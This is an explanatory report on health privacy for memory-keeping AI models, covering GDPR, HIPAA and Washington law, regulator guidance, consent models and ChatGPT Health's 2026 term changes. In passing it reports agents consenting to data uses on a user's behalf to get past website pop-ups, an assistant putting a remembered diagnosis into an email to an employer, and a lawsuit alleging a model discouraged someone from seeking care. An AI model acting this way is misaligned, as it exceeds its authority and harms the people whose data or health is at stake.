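A public hospital in Lisbon that runs an assistant for its patients can usually meet both conditions without asking Maria for consent. Its Article 6 basis would be its public task, and its Article 9 exception the provision of health care under Article 9(2)(h). That exception must be based on national or EU law, or on a contract with a health professional, and the people responsible for the data must be bound by a duty of secrecy. This resembles HIPAA's permission for treatment. These grounds would not cover a software supplier that wanted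 to use Maria's conversations to improve a product for other customers.

Under Article 6, the operator of a consumer assistant can probably base an account with memory on its contract with Maria, but Article 9 has no exception for contracts. The operator could hardly claim to provide health care either, since no health professional is involved and OpenAI says its own health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This leaves explicit consent, an express and specific agreement that Maria can later withdraw.

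The ICO doubts that explicit consent will be easy to obtain for AI agents. People need a genuine choice, which they have if the service works properly without sensitive data, or if it offers more personalisation to those who want it. An assistant that answered Maria's question about nausea only if it could remember her answer forever would be unlikely to give her that choice. The ICO adds that agents' complicated data flows make it harder to explain what people are agreeing to and to remove their data if they withdraw consent.

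A user's consent also does not cover other people's health data. If Maria writes that her mother has dementia, the assistant holds health data about her mother, who has not consented, and Maria cannot consent for her. No Article 9 exception fits this case well. An operator can at least avoid saving such a remark as a memory that lasts for years.

Safety notes like the ones ChatGPT keeps about users at risk of suicide are also hard to justify under the GDPR. Article 9 allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and Maria presumably could consent, since she would be typing at the time. A European operator would need either her consent in advance or a national law that permits such notes in the public interest.

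### Who answers for the services an assistant calls

The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions, under a contract that Article 28 requires. For the portal assistant, Maria's hospital is the controller and the software company is its processor. The operator of the consumer assistant that Maria chose herself is also a controller.

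Assistants complicate this when they use outside services for searches, translations or bookings. The Spanish data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), works through the possibilities in the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The 71-page document came out on 18 February, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). It addresses organisations that use agents in their work and leaves out domestic use, so it fits the hospital better than the consumer assistant. The articles it interprets bind both. Applied to Maria's hospital, the AEPD's cases come out like this:

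| What the hospital's assistant does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up a clinic's opening hours without identifying anyone | None under the GDPR |
| Has a general leaflet translated by a service that keeps a history for each user | Processor |
| Sends Maria's visit note to another company's language model for a summary | Processor |
| Sends Maria's treatment costs to her insurer | Separate controller |

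If the language model company used Maria's visit note to train its own models, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis and Article 9 exception. The AEPD expects the hospital to check the supplier's terms for such reuse before it connects the service.

An agent can also create relationships that nobody intended, since it might accept terms or consent to data uses on Maria's behalf to get past a website's pop-up. A box ticked by software would be hard to describe as her explicit consent. The AEPD advises against letting agents consent automatically without some control, and suggests giving outside services one-time tokens in place of a user's identity. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, the Dutch authority also warned in February 2026 about agents with broad access to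 systems, and reminded organisations that they remain fully accountable for such agents.

### Article 5 and a memory built to grow

Three principles in Article 5 fit badly with an assistant whose selling point is that it remembers more each month:

- *Purpose limitation* requires a controller to collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not to use them later in a way that conflicts with those purposes.
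- *Data minimisation* limits the data to what those purposes require.
- *Storage limitation* forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require.

All of them depend on how the operator defines the purpose. If the purpose is "to personalise your experience", two years of remarks are arguably all necessary, because any of them could make some future reply more personal. The ICO names this as a risk with agents, whose makers may set purposes broadly enough to cover everything the product might do. A 2013 joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague. "To check new medicines against the ones you take" would be specific enough, and it would justify keeping the record of sertraline but not the remarks about the wedding.

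The ICO also says that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Memory in a general assistant comes close to what the ICO warns against, because it saves facts before anyone knows which question they will help to answer. Some of the people the ICO consulted defended wide access, arguing that an agent with more context learns faster and gives better answers. Others wanted users to choose at the start what an agent may see, and perhaps to allow it more once it had proved reliable.

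Both positions have some merit. Nobody could have predicted in Maria's first week that a sore knee would make her antidepressant relevant fourteen months later, and a strict rule against keeping data in case it matters would have prevented the bleeding warning. But the example supports keeping a list of current medicines much more than it supports keeping her complaint about nausea or a model's paragraph on her mood that spring. An operator that sorted memories by purpose could keep what the warning depends on and delete most of the rest. The GDPR sets no maximum retention period in years, so the operator has to justify each period itself and, under Article 5(2), be able to show its reasoning.

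### What the Spanish authority would build

Article 25 requires a controller to build these principles into the system from the start. Under its second paragraph, the system may process only the data needed for each specific purpose unless the user chooses otherwise. This limits how much data it collects, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The AEPD's guidance gives engineering advice on meeting these requirements, including measures for controlling an agent's memory.

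It describes two extremes for organising memory. In one, the organisation puts everything into a single repository and leaves the agent to decide what to use. In the other, it divides the memory by purpose, then by case and by user. Maria's assistant could keep her medicines and her restaurants in separate compartments, so that a search for a wine tasting would never reach her prescription. But an allergy recorded in the health compartment wouldn't reach the restaurant suggestions unless she allowed it.

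OpenAI offers a version of this choice to American users, who can keep health memories apart from the rest by setting up a project whose memory stays inside it. In Europe, Article 25 would arguably require health memories to be separate unless the user decides to combine them. Separating memories doesn't solve the problem of inference, though. A record of Maria's bad sleep could be stored in a separate memory for running and still point to her diagnosis.

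The AEPD advises setting separate retention periods for each category of data and each component of the system, and leaves their length to the controller. A controller might reasonably delete a complaint about nausea after a few weeks, but should keep a drug allergy for as long as the account exists. The AEPD also recommends letting users switch off persistent memory, which it distinguishes from prompting the model to ignore stored data. If Maria typed "ignore what you know about my depression", the record would still be stored.

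The AEPD also recommends regular cleaning of long-term memory. The software would remove unused or outdated entries, look for contradictions, delete stray passwords and condense what remains. It could also require users to do periodic cleanups. Condensing needs care in a health assistant because a model that merges ten old notes into one creates a new derived memory. Unless the software then deletes the ten notes and records where the new one came from, cleaning adds another copy of any diagnosis they contain.

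The AEPD uses "traceability" to mean knowing where a piece of data came from, who changed it and when, and what it was used for. One reason it gives for this is to help people exercise their rights, and to manage consent in particular. With such a record, an operator could trace the entry "avoids ibuprofen because of medication," which a search for "depression" would miss, back to Maria's first message about her diagnosis.

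A record detailed enough to do this is itself sensitive. The AEPD warns that activity logs can turn into surveillance of users, especially when one language model serves many purposes and keeps the prompts for all of them. It suggests that shared components log only the source and type of each request, while each activity keeps its own log with the content. It also advises replacing names with codes in the logs and setting expiry dates for entries.

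The guidance is one national authority's advice, and it contains no tests of whether any of these measures work. Portugal's authority would not have to follow it. The ICO describes its report as early thoughts, and in May 2026 it announced plans for dedicated guidance on AI agents and a code of practice on AI (ICO, 2026).

### Impact assessments and automated decisions

Article 35 requires a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, including large-scale use of special category data. The AEPD notes that using an agent does not by itself trigger this duty. However, a health assistant with millions of users would meet the condition. The controller has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, Article 36 requires the controller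 to consult the supervisory authority before starting.

Memory adds risks that an assessment of an ordinary chatbot would miss. The AEPD describes feedback loops, in which an agent stores its own output and later uses it to generate more, so that a mistake or a bias grows stronger with each round. The ICO notes that one wrong entry in an agent's memory, whether the agent copied it or made it up, can affect many later decisions. The AEPD also warns of *model leakage*, when a person extracts confidential information through a series of harmless-looking questions. An assessment can also go out of date without any change to the software, because an assistant holds far more about Maria after two years than after a week. Article 35 requires a review when the risk changes.

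Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The AEPD, following earlier European guidance, considers whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a lasting effect on them, or exclude or discriminate against them. An assistant's reply about ibuprofen would normally fall outside the article, because Maria decides what to take. The article would apply if her hospital's assistant read her stored history and moved her down the waiting list for knee surgery, or if an insurer's software refused her cover because of an old summary that mentions depression. Because these decisions use health data, Article 22(4) would permit them only with her explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and would require safeguards in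 either case.

Article 22 may still apply when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a risk flag that an assistant attaches to Maria's file and a hurried clerk always follows. The AEPD says that a reviewer needs training, independence, the relevant information, enough time for each case and the authority to change the result. It also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system's output without examining it.

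### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited special category data to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, but the Commission dropped this change from the official version. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* summarises that version. The change would have undone much of the two rulings on inference. Maria's questions about sleep and tablets would probably have lost special category protection, although the statement "Takes sertraline for depression" would have kept it.

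The official proposal did include a narrower definition of personal data, which would have depended on whether the particular company holding the data could realistically identify the person. A model supplier that received Maria's messages with a code in place of her identity might have had no obligations to her under the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for replacing identities with codes. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed the narrower definition.

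The Council did accept easier rules for AI. The Commission had proposed an Article 88c, now 88bis in the Council's text, that would let companies rely on *legitimate interest* when they process personal data for AI. This Article 6 basis lets a company use data without asking permission if it has a good reason of its own, but the company must normally weigh its interest against the person's rights. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text presumes the company's interest prevails, even for chats people wrote years ago. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also sees a weakening of data protection.

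*The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives a calmer reading of the Commission's original proposal, noting that companies would still have to show necessity, minimise the data and let people object. noyb argues, in response to the Council's version, that these duties apply to all processing anyway, so mentioning them adds no protection. Both can be right about the text. In practice, the change would shift the work from the company, which now has to make its case, to Maria, who would have to find out about the processing and object.

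A new Article 6 basis would not be enough for Maria's health data, because Article 9 still applies. The Commission therefore also proposed an Article 9 exception for developing and operating AI. A company using it would have to try to keep special category data out, remove any it found and, where removal would take disproportionate effort, prevent the data from appearing in the AI's output. White reports that the Council's position also allows the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. The Commission's exception covers data included by accident, so it suits a company training on Maria's general chats better than a health assistant that asks her for the data. The assistant would probably still need her explicit consent to remember the diagnosis.

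Other critics consider the reform too timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) welcomes the AI provisions because the EU's data protection board had left the legal questions open. But it objects that the package leaves enforcement with the same authorities, which it expects to interpret the new exemptions as narrowly as they have interpreted everything else.

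None of this is law yet. White reported on 22 October that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-Omnibus' *Data Privacy Ranking*. A separate part of the package, which amends the EU's AI Act, reached a provisional agreement in May.

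### Health assistants on offer in Europe

Maria could not connect her Lisbon hospital to Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the first trial in January 2026, and the company's help page still limits the feature to users in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributes the exclusion to local regulations that require additional compliance measures, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* (2026) points to stricter rules on health data. Neither outlet attributes its explanation to OpenAI. Regulation aside, the feature connects only to American hospital systems.

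Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health, as Notebookcheck notes. In Lisbon, Maria could type in her diagnosis, upload a photograph of her prescription and build up much the same store of health data. Her entries would lack the additional encryption that OpenAI gives connected records, and Article 9 would apply to every entry that reveals her depression.

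## How consent is asked for, renewed and withdrawn

An operator whose assistant remembers Maria's depression will usually need her consent if she lives in Lisbon, and often if she lives in Seattle. Most services ask when people open an account. At that point Maria hasn't mentioned the diagnosis, and nobody can tell her that a question about her knee will lead the model to record "avoids ibuprofen because of medication". The operator may not yet have designed the feature that will mention her prescription when she asks about a wine tasting. She can agree to "memory" in general, but she can't know what the assistant will remember, what it will infer, or where that information will appear.

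A longer notice at sign-up wouldn't help much, because few people read notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), invited 543 students to join a made-up social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Almost all the students missed clauses that let the network pass their data to employers and take their first-born child as payment.

### Four ways of asking

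Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A biobank stores blood and tissue samples, often with medical records, for studies that nobody has designed yet, so it can't describe those studies to donors in advance. An assistant could use any of the consent models that researchers developed in response.

| Model | What the person agrees to | What Maria would see |
|---|---|---|
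| One-off | One described use | A single screen about memory at sign-up |
| Broad | A wide range of future uses within stated limits | One agreement to anything that supports her health |
| Tiered | The categories she picks from a list | Separate boxes for medicines, mood, watch data and model training |
| Dynamic | Choices that she reviews and changes over time | A permanent page of choices, and a question when something new comes up |

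Jane Kaye and colleagues set out the last model in *Dynamic consent* (2015). They proposed a personal online interface where participants receive news of the research, give or refuse consent to new uses, and change earlier answers. Participants can still choose to give broad consent and hear from the researchers less often.

*Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, 2013) defends broad consent, provided a competent committee examines each new study. It argues that asking donors about every project shifts the job of ethical review onto them. No such committee examines new features in a consumer assistant, so if Maria gave broad consent to the assistant, she would be relying on the company to review its own plans.

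Offering more choice does not seem to raise or lower participation much. *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Sanderson et al., 2017) randomly assigned 13,000 American patients to read about a biobank with either tiered or broad consent. About two-thirds of each group were willing to join. However, the biobank was hypothetical, and only about one in six people invited completed the survey.

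Ludman and colleagues studied real consent decisions in *Glad You Asked* (2010). Researchers running a genetic study of dementia asked participants for new consent to put their existing data into a federal database, and about 86% agreed. In a survey of some of those who agreed, 90% considered it important that they had been asked. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that people wouldn't mind if no one asked them.

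Fatigue is the main practical objection to dynamic consent. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap et al., 2020) pooled eight smartphone health studies with more than 100,000 participants and found that the median participant stayed active for five and a half days. People who stop opening an app won't review their choices in it. Persistent assistants have an advantage, since Maria comes back with questions of her own and the operator can raise a choice when it becomes relevant. But if the assistant asked permission every time it used her records, three health questions a week would lead to 312 requests in two years.

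Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, argues against adding consent steps for AI in Britain's National Health Service. Pruski considers the existing consent rules adequate and thinks that evaluating and regulating the technology protects patients better than a burdensome consent process. The argument is strongest for a tool that helps a radiologist read a scan, because a clinician is responsible for the result and patients expect the hospital to choose its equipment. It applies less well to a company that keeps Maria's remarks for years and can change what it does with them.

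ChatGPT mixes several of the consent models. Users who connect Apple Health choose which categories of data to share, which is tiered consent. Users who connect a hospital record have less control. OpenAI warned in *What is ChatGPT Health?*, its help page for the first trial, that the import could include anything in the person's record. If Maria wanted help with her cholesterol results, she might have to share her depression diagnosis too.

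### Three legal tests for a valid yes

The GDPR defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Article 7 adds conditions, and Article 9(2)(a) requires consent for health data to be explicit. HIPAA sets out the contents of an authorization in section 164.508. Washington's My Health My Data Act defines consent similarly to the GDPR and also lists what does not count as consent.

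| | GDPR, explicit consent | HIPAA authorization | Washington, consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | An express statement | A signature and date, on paper or electronic | A clear opt-in act |
| What the request must state | Who the controller is, each purpose, and the right to withdraw | The information, who releases it, who receives it, why, and how to revoke | The kinds of data, the purpose, the kinds of recipients, and how to withdraw |
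| What does not count | Silence, pre-ticked boxes, a request buried among other terms | A form that lacks a required element or has expired | Accepting general terms of use, closing a window, agreement won by deceptive design |
| If the person refuses | She must suffer no detriment | A provider usually cannot withhold treatment | The company may not unlawfully discriminate against her for using her rights |
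| Expiry | No fixed period | A date or event that the form must name | None for collection; one year for permission to sell |

Under Washington's law, a company needs consent to collect health data for a stated purpose, unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer asked for. "Collect" includes retaining and inferring. If Maria types "remember that I take sertraline", the operator can argue that she asked for the memory. In the two audits, ChatGPT created roughly 95% of saved memories without a request, and the argument is much weaker for those. Sharing the data with another company requires separate consent.

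Maria doesn't ordinarily sign a HIPAA authorization when she connects her hospital's portal to a consumer assistant. She is using her right to obtain her own records, so the connection needs no expiry date. She also doesn't see the warning, required on every authorization form, that the recipient may pass the information on and that HIPAA may then no longer protect it.

None of the three laws sets a general timetable for renewing consent to memory. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals. It also considers the original consent no longer valid if the processing changes considerably. The second point matters more for an assistant, since the product may change several times a year.

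### What withdrawal stops

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, Maria can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If she agreed with one tap, the operator can't make her write a letter. When she withdraws, the operator must stop any processing that relied on her consent, but its earlier use of the data remains lawful. It may continue processing that had a different legal basis from the start, such as keeping invoices for tax purposes. The Board's guidelines don't allow a company to switch to another basis once there is a problem with the consent.

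A patient must revoke a HIPAA authorization in writing, and revoking it doesn't undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on the authorization. Suppose Maria let her hospital send records to a study of antidepressants and then changed her mind. The hospital would have to stop sending them, but the researchers could keep using what they needed to preserve the integrity of the study. The hospital could also keep using her records for treatment, payment and operations, which never required her permission. In Washington state, she can withdraw consent to further collection and sharing, and has a separate right to deletion.

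In ChatGPT, withdrawal is spread across several controls, and each stops only part of what the assistant does with Maria's data:

- Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps later chats out of training. According to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), it does not reach data that OpenAI has already used.
- Disconnecting a hospital removes the synced copy, but not the conversations about it or the memories made from them.
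- Locking a chat hides it behind a PIN. It changes neither how long OpenAI keeps the chat nor whether the company may use it to improve models, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.
- A temporary chat creates no memories. If Maria saves it because the answer was useful, it becomes an ordinary chat, and her account's settings for memory and model improvement then apply.

The AI Downside, an anonymous site, also describes a September discussion thread in which users complained that the training setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. Several users in the EU wrote that theirs had stayed off, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The complaints are unconfirmed, but an operator could settle such a dispute with a dated log of every change to the setting and who made it. Article 7(1) of the GDPR already requires a company to be able to prove that a person consented.

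### How ChatGPT's health terms changed in 2026

OpenAI changed the terms of its health feature three times in the ten months after the first trial began. Suppose Maria joined that trial in January.

| Date | Where ChatGPT could use her health information | Training on her conversations | Permission to use connected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Only in a separate health space with its own memory | None from the health space | She connects each source to the space herself |
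| 23 July | In any conversation; memories from health chats can carry over | None from chats that use connected data, whatever her settings | ChatGPT asks each time unless she chooses "always allow" |
| 14 September | As in July | As in July | New connections no longer ask each time, except for sensitive actions |
| 19 November | As in July | Chats that refer to connected data, and content derived from it, may improve models if her settings allow | As in September |

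In the January version, ChatGPT could bring details such as a recent house move from an ordinary chat into the protected health space, but OpenAI promised that health information and memories would never flow back. If a user started a health conversation elsewhere, ChatGPT suggested moving it into the health space. An app that Maria had already connected to ChatGPT had to ask for her permission again before it could work there, so users were asked to renew consent whenever data crossed into a more sensitive setting.

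OpenAI dropped this separation in July because most health conversations took place outside the space, and it called moving there "an unnecessary step". In exchange, it promised not to train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT".

OpenAI explained the September change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. Their only alternative was to approve every request, so some may have been tired of the prompts rather than relaxed about the data. The remaining users, up to 30%, had kept the prompts on, and new users who want them must now find the setting themselves. The change covered only new connections, so Maria's permission from July would have stayed as she left it. By late November, OpenAI's help page described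 the same default without limiting it to new connections.

The November change reversed the assurance on training. In its revised privacy notice, OpenAI says it wants "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". It still excludes synced records from model improvement, but it may now use chats in which the model explains a line from those records.

OpenAI announced the September change in its release notes, among entries about voices, documents and shopping. A week later it introduced a Privacy Center, a page that explains and links to the privacy settings. In early November, OpenAI's help page still carried the July assurance on training. The new terms appeared in the notice dated 19 November and in a revised help page, and neither mentions an email, a prompt or a new request for agreement. Under the notice, OpenAI publishes each new version with its date and "may" also send an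 email or notification if the change is material.

Maria's old chats would now be in two places. Those from the first trial remain in a separate Health Project, a folder whose memories are not used to personalize other chats. The help page gives this separate memory as an example of the controls that carried over but does not mention the January promise on training. Her chats since July are in her ordinary history. The November notice sets no cut-off date, so as worded it covers conversations she had while OpenAI was promising not to train on them.

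### Whether users agreed to the November change

Maria left the training setting on, which is the default, but that did not show that she wanted OpenAI to train on chats that used her records. In July the company had told her that the setting made no difference to those chats. OpenAI's best argument is that she could have turned it off. For the setting to count as her decision, though, OpenAI would have to ask her after telling her what it now controls.

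If OpenAI offered the feature in Europe, the GDPR would clearly require that. The Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent, and a setting that is on by default works the same way. Training a general model is also a separate purpose from answering Maria's questions, so it would need its own explicit consent.

HIPAA doesn't cover the consumer product. A hospital's supplier that wanted to use identifiable patient chats to build a general product would need signed authorizations that stated the purpose and an expiry date, and a settings page would not meet those conditions.

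Washington's law is the most immediate problem, because OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of this information may be consumer health data under that law. A company may not use such data for a purpose missing from its health privacy policy until it has disclosed the purpose and obtained the consumer's affirmative consent. Updating the policy meets the disclosure requirement, but existing users like Maria do not appear to have given affirmative consent. OpenAI has a better case with people who connected their records after 19 November, since they could read the new terms first, though much depends on whether the sign-up screens asked about training separately.

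The FTC could also treat the change as unfair, as it did in the Gateway Learning case. In February 2024 it warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms to allow training on data they already held. OpenAI could meet most of these objections by limiting the new use to chats that begin after a user has agreed to it. When it asks, it could explain that real health conversations may well help it build a better model.

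### Consent as a defence in court

A ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI in federal court in southern California, alleging that the company disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that on 19 August OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case, arguing that "she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which it says tell users that their prompts may go to third parties.

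The defence relies on users' acceptance of general terms, which Washington's law does not count as consent. It can succeed elsewhere in the United States. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that judges should ask whether a reasonable user who read the terms would understand that she was agreeing to the practice in question. This test favours companies with clear terms, even if nobody reads them. It is harder to satisfy when a general policy permits a practice but a more specific promise rules it out, as OpenAI's July assurance did for training on health chats.

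Another suit challenges the health feature directly. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on 22 July, the day before Health in ChatGPT opened to the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026), Winters alleges that an older model, GPT-4o, talked him out of seeking care for about six weeks before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. The case is mainly about medical harm but includes an invasion-of-privacy claim. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to delete training data connected with the alleged conduct and to halt the health feature until independent auditors find it safe.

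Litigation can also expose chats that users never agreed to share. Axios reports that news organizations suing OpenAI over copyright obtained access to millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was supposed to delete after 30 days. An honest consent request would mention this possibility, since Maria can't take back a chat once the other side's lawyers have it.

### People who cannot simply agree

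When Maria sets up the health feature, it asks for her family history, which could include her mother's dementia, although Maria cannot consent for her mother. OpenAI's notice lists family health history among the information the company collects, and its help page recommends a separate account or project for exploring someone else's records. That advice keeps her mother's test results separate from Maria's, but it doesn't give her mother a say.

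Asking the mother for consent each time would be impractical, and it could reveal what Maria had been discussing. The operator can intrude less by storing only what helps Maria, such as "a parent had dementia", and leaving out the mother's name, dates and behaviour. It could also keep relatives' information out of training and advertising, whatever Maria's own settings are.

Consent works differently for teenagers because parents may consent for them in some matters but not others. OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in July. By November, its help page also covered teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. According to the page, the parent can turn the feature off, and the teenager can see that setting but can't change it. If the parent turns the feature off, OpenAI disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data, but existing chats remain. If the parent later turns it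 back on, the teenager must reconnect everything.

Such a control lets parents veto the feature but does not require their consent, since the feature is available until they object. Article 8 of the GDPR sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent alone to online services, and lets countries lower it to 13, as Portugal has. US federal law requires online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13.

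A parent's veto can also conflict with a teenager's medical rights. In Washington State, a fifteen-year-old can start outpatient mental health treatment without a parent's consent, and HIPAA generally doesn't treat the parent as the child's representative for care the child lawfully consented to alone. That teenager might connect the clinic's records to an assistant and then lose the connection because a parent switched off a setting. A reasonable design would let parents block the feature without showing them what it stores, and would tell the teenager before deleting anything.

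Adults can lose the ability to make decisions, for a few days during a severe illness or permanently through dementia. Under HIPAA, a person with legal authority to make health care decisions for a patient can generally act on the patient's behalf, including by signing or revoking an authorization. The GDPR leaves it to national law to determine who may act for such an adult. In Portugal, a court can appoint someone to support an adult and can limit that person's powers to what the adult can't manage alone. A consumer assistant has no comparable procedure unless its operator builds one.

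Depression doesn't by itself make Maria unable to consent. An operator shouldn't try to judge her capacity from her messages, because that would be another sensitive inference about her health. Instead, the operator could let Maria name, while she is well, a person who may pause the memory or disconnect records for her but may not read them. It could also avoid asking for wider permissions in a conversation about a crisis, when she is least likely to weigh the request.

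### A renewal schedule for Maria

An operator needs a way to decide which changes are important enough to ask users about, and British medical law offers a test that could apply to changes in memory. As Pruski explains, the Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015) that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Most people would care if a company began training models on their health chats, and Maria, who hides her Thursday appointment from her manager, has given the assistant reason to think she would mind more than most.

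The following schedule applies that test to her two years. It goes beyond what American law requires.

| When | Event | Ask Maria? |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | She connects her hospital | Yes, about which records to import and what they are for |
| Week 1 | She mentions depression and sertraline | Yes, once: keep this, and use it to check medicines? |
| Month 5 | The model infers from her sleep that her mood is falling | Yes, before it saves the inference |
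| Month 8 | The same hospital sends a new prescription | No; list it where she can see it |
| Month 14 | The sertraline note triggers a warning about ibuprofen | No; she agreed to this use, and the reply can mention the note |
| Month 16 | The operator wants to train models on her health chats | Yes, separately, with "no" as the default and only for future chats |
| Month 18 | Her records could inform advice on a wine tasting | Yes, the first time health data would enter an unrelated topic |
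| Month 20 | A new agent can send messages and buy things for her | Yes, before it can read any health memory |
| Month 21 | A newer model replaces the old one for the same tasks | No |

Maria would answer six questions in two years, plus a short yearly review, instead of the 312 she would face if the assistant asked every time. The event in month 20 is plausible. In November, OpenAI began making Health available to its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Some users can exchange texts with their dot through an outside messaging company, and the dot uses the same memory and connected apps there as in ChatGPT. A person who connected her records in July to understand a blood test would have had little reason to expect her health to come up in a text message.

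Some events should prompt a new request for consent whenever they happen, such as a user moving to a country or state with different rules, or a teenager reaching the age at which they can decide alone. If the company is sold, the new owner should ask before using the memories for any purpose of its own. If the operator adds a hosting supplier that only stores the data on its instructions, it should mention this in the privacy notice but need not ask for consent again.

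The yearly review would list what the assistant remembers about Maria's health and what it uses each item for. The operator also has to decide what to do if she ignores it. Treating silence as agreement to something new would fail all three legal tests, while deleting everything could remove a warning that she relies on. A workable rule is to add no new uses, end optional ones such as training, and continue the medicine check she chose. If she hasn't opened the assistant for a year, it could stop syncing her hospital records until she returns.

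At the end of the second year, Maria asks the assistant to forget her diagnosis. The operator may need to ask whether she wants the assistant to stop using the diagnosis or to delete it, because her answer affects the warning about ibuprofen. The operator shouldn't ask her why, or make her confirm the request on several screens when she gave her original consent with a single tap.

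## Keeping remembered health facts to the uses a person agreed to

In her first week, Maria agreed that the assistant could keep her depression diagnosis and use it to check medicines. Suppose that ten months later her manager asks why she is never free on Thursday afternoons, and Maria tells the assistant to draft a friendly reply offering Wednesdays instead. The saved diagnosis is in the model's context, and the draft says that she has regular appointments for depression. Maria skims the draft and sends it to her manager.

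Maria's employer learned something that she had told the assistant only to get medical advice. She had consented to the memory and had asked for the email. Nobody broke into her account, and the operator passed nothing to another company.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory in 2004 that accounts for this harm. *Contextual integrity* holds that each setting has norms about how information should move, and that a flow violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists five elements that specify a norm:

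| Element | Maria asks about nausea | The assistant drafts the email |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria | Maria |
| Type of information | Her diagnosis and drug | Her diagnosis |
| Sender | Maria | Maria, in words the model chose |
| Recipient | The assistant | Her manager |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it moves) | In confidence, for advice | To explain an absence, with no promise of confidence |

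Maria agreed only to the terms in the middle column. Keeping her diagnosis secret from everyone would not solve the problem, because a new doctor needs it, and Maria might choose to tell her employer's personnel department if she applied for adjusted hours. The GDPR's purpose limitation rests on a similar idea, though a purpose as broad as personalisation might cover the email too.

Maria may not think to warn the assistant. Zaman and Hoque cite research in which most users assumed that what they disclosed would stay within that chat.

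### The CIMemories benchmark

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how often models put remembered facts in the wrong message. They invented ten adults and gave each of them three life events, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. A language model then wrote up to seven facts about each event in each of nine areas of life, including health, mental health, money and schedules. Each person had 147 facts on average.

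The researchers also wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a recipient, such as a loan application to a bank's loan officer. The model under test received all of one person's memories and an instruction to write the complete message. The memories came in a template taken from ChatGPT in September 2025, which included the statement that they "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".

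To decide what belonged in each message, the researchers had GPT-5 label every fact as necessary or inappropriate for every task. GPT-5 played three kinds of people known from opinion surveys: one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three agreed. An average task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones. The other 56 or so, more than a third, had no agreed label, so the benchmark does not score them.

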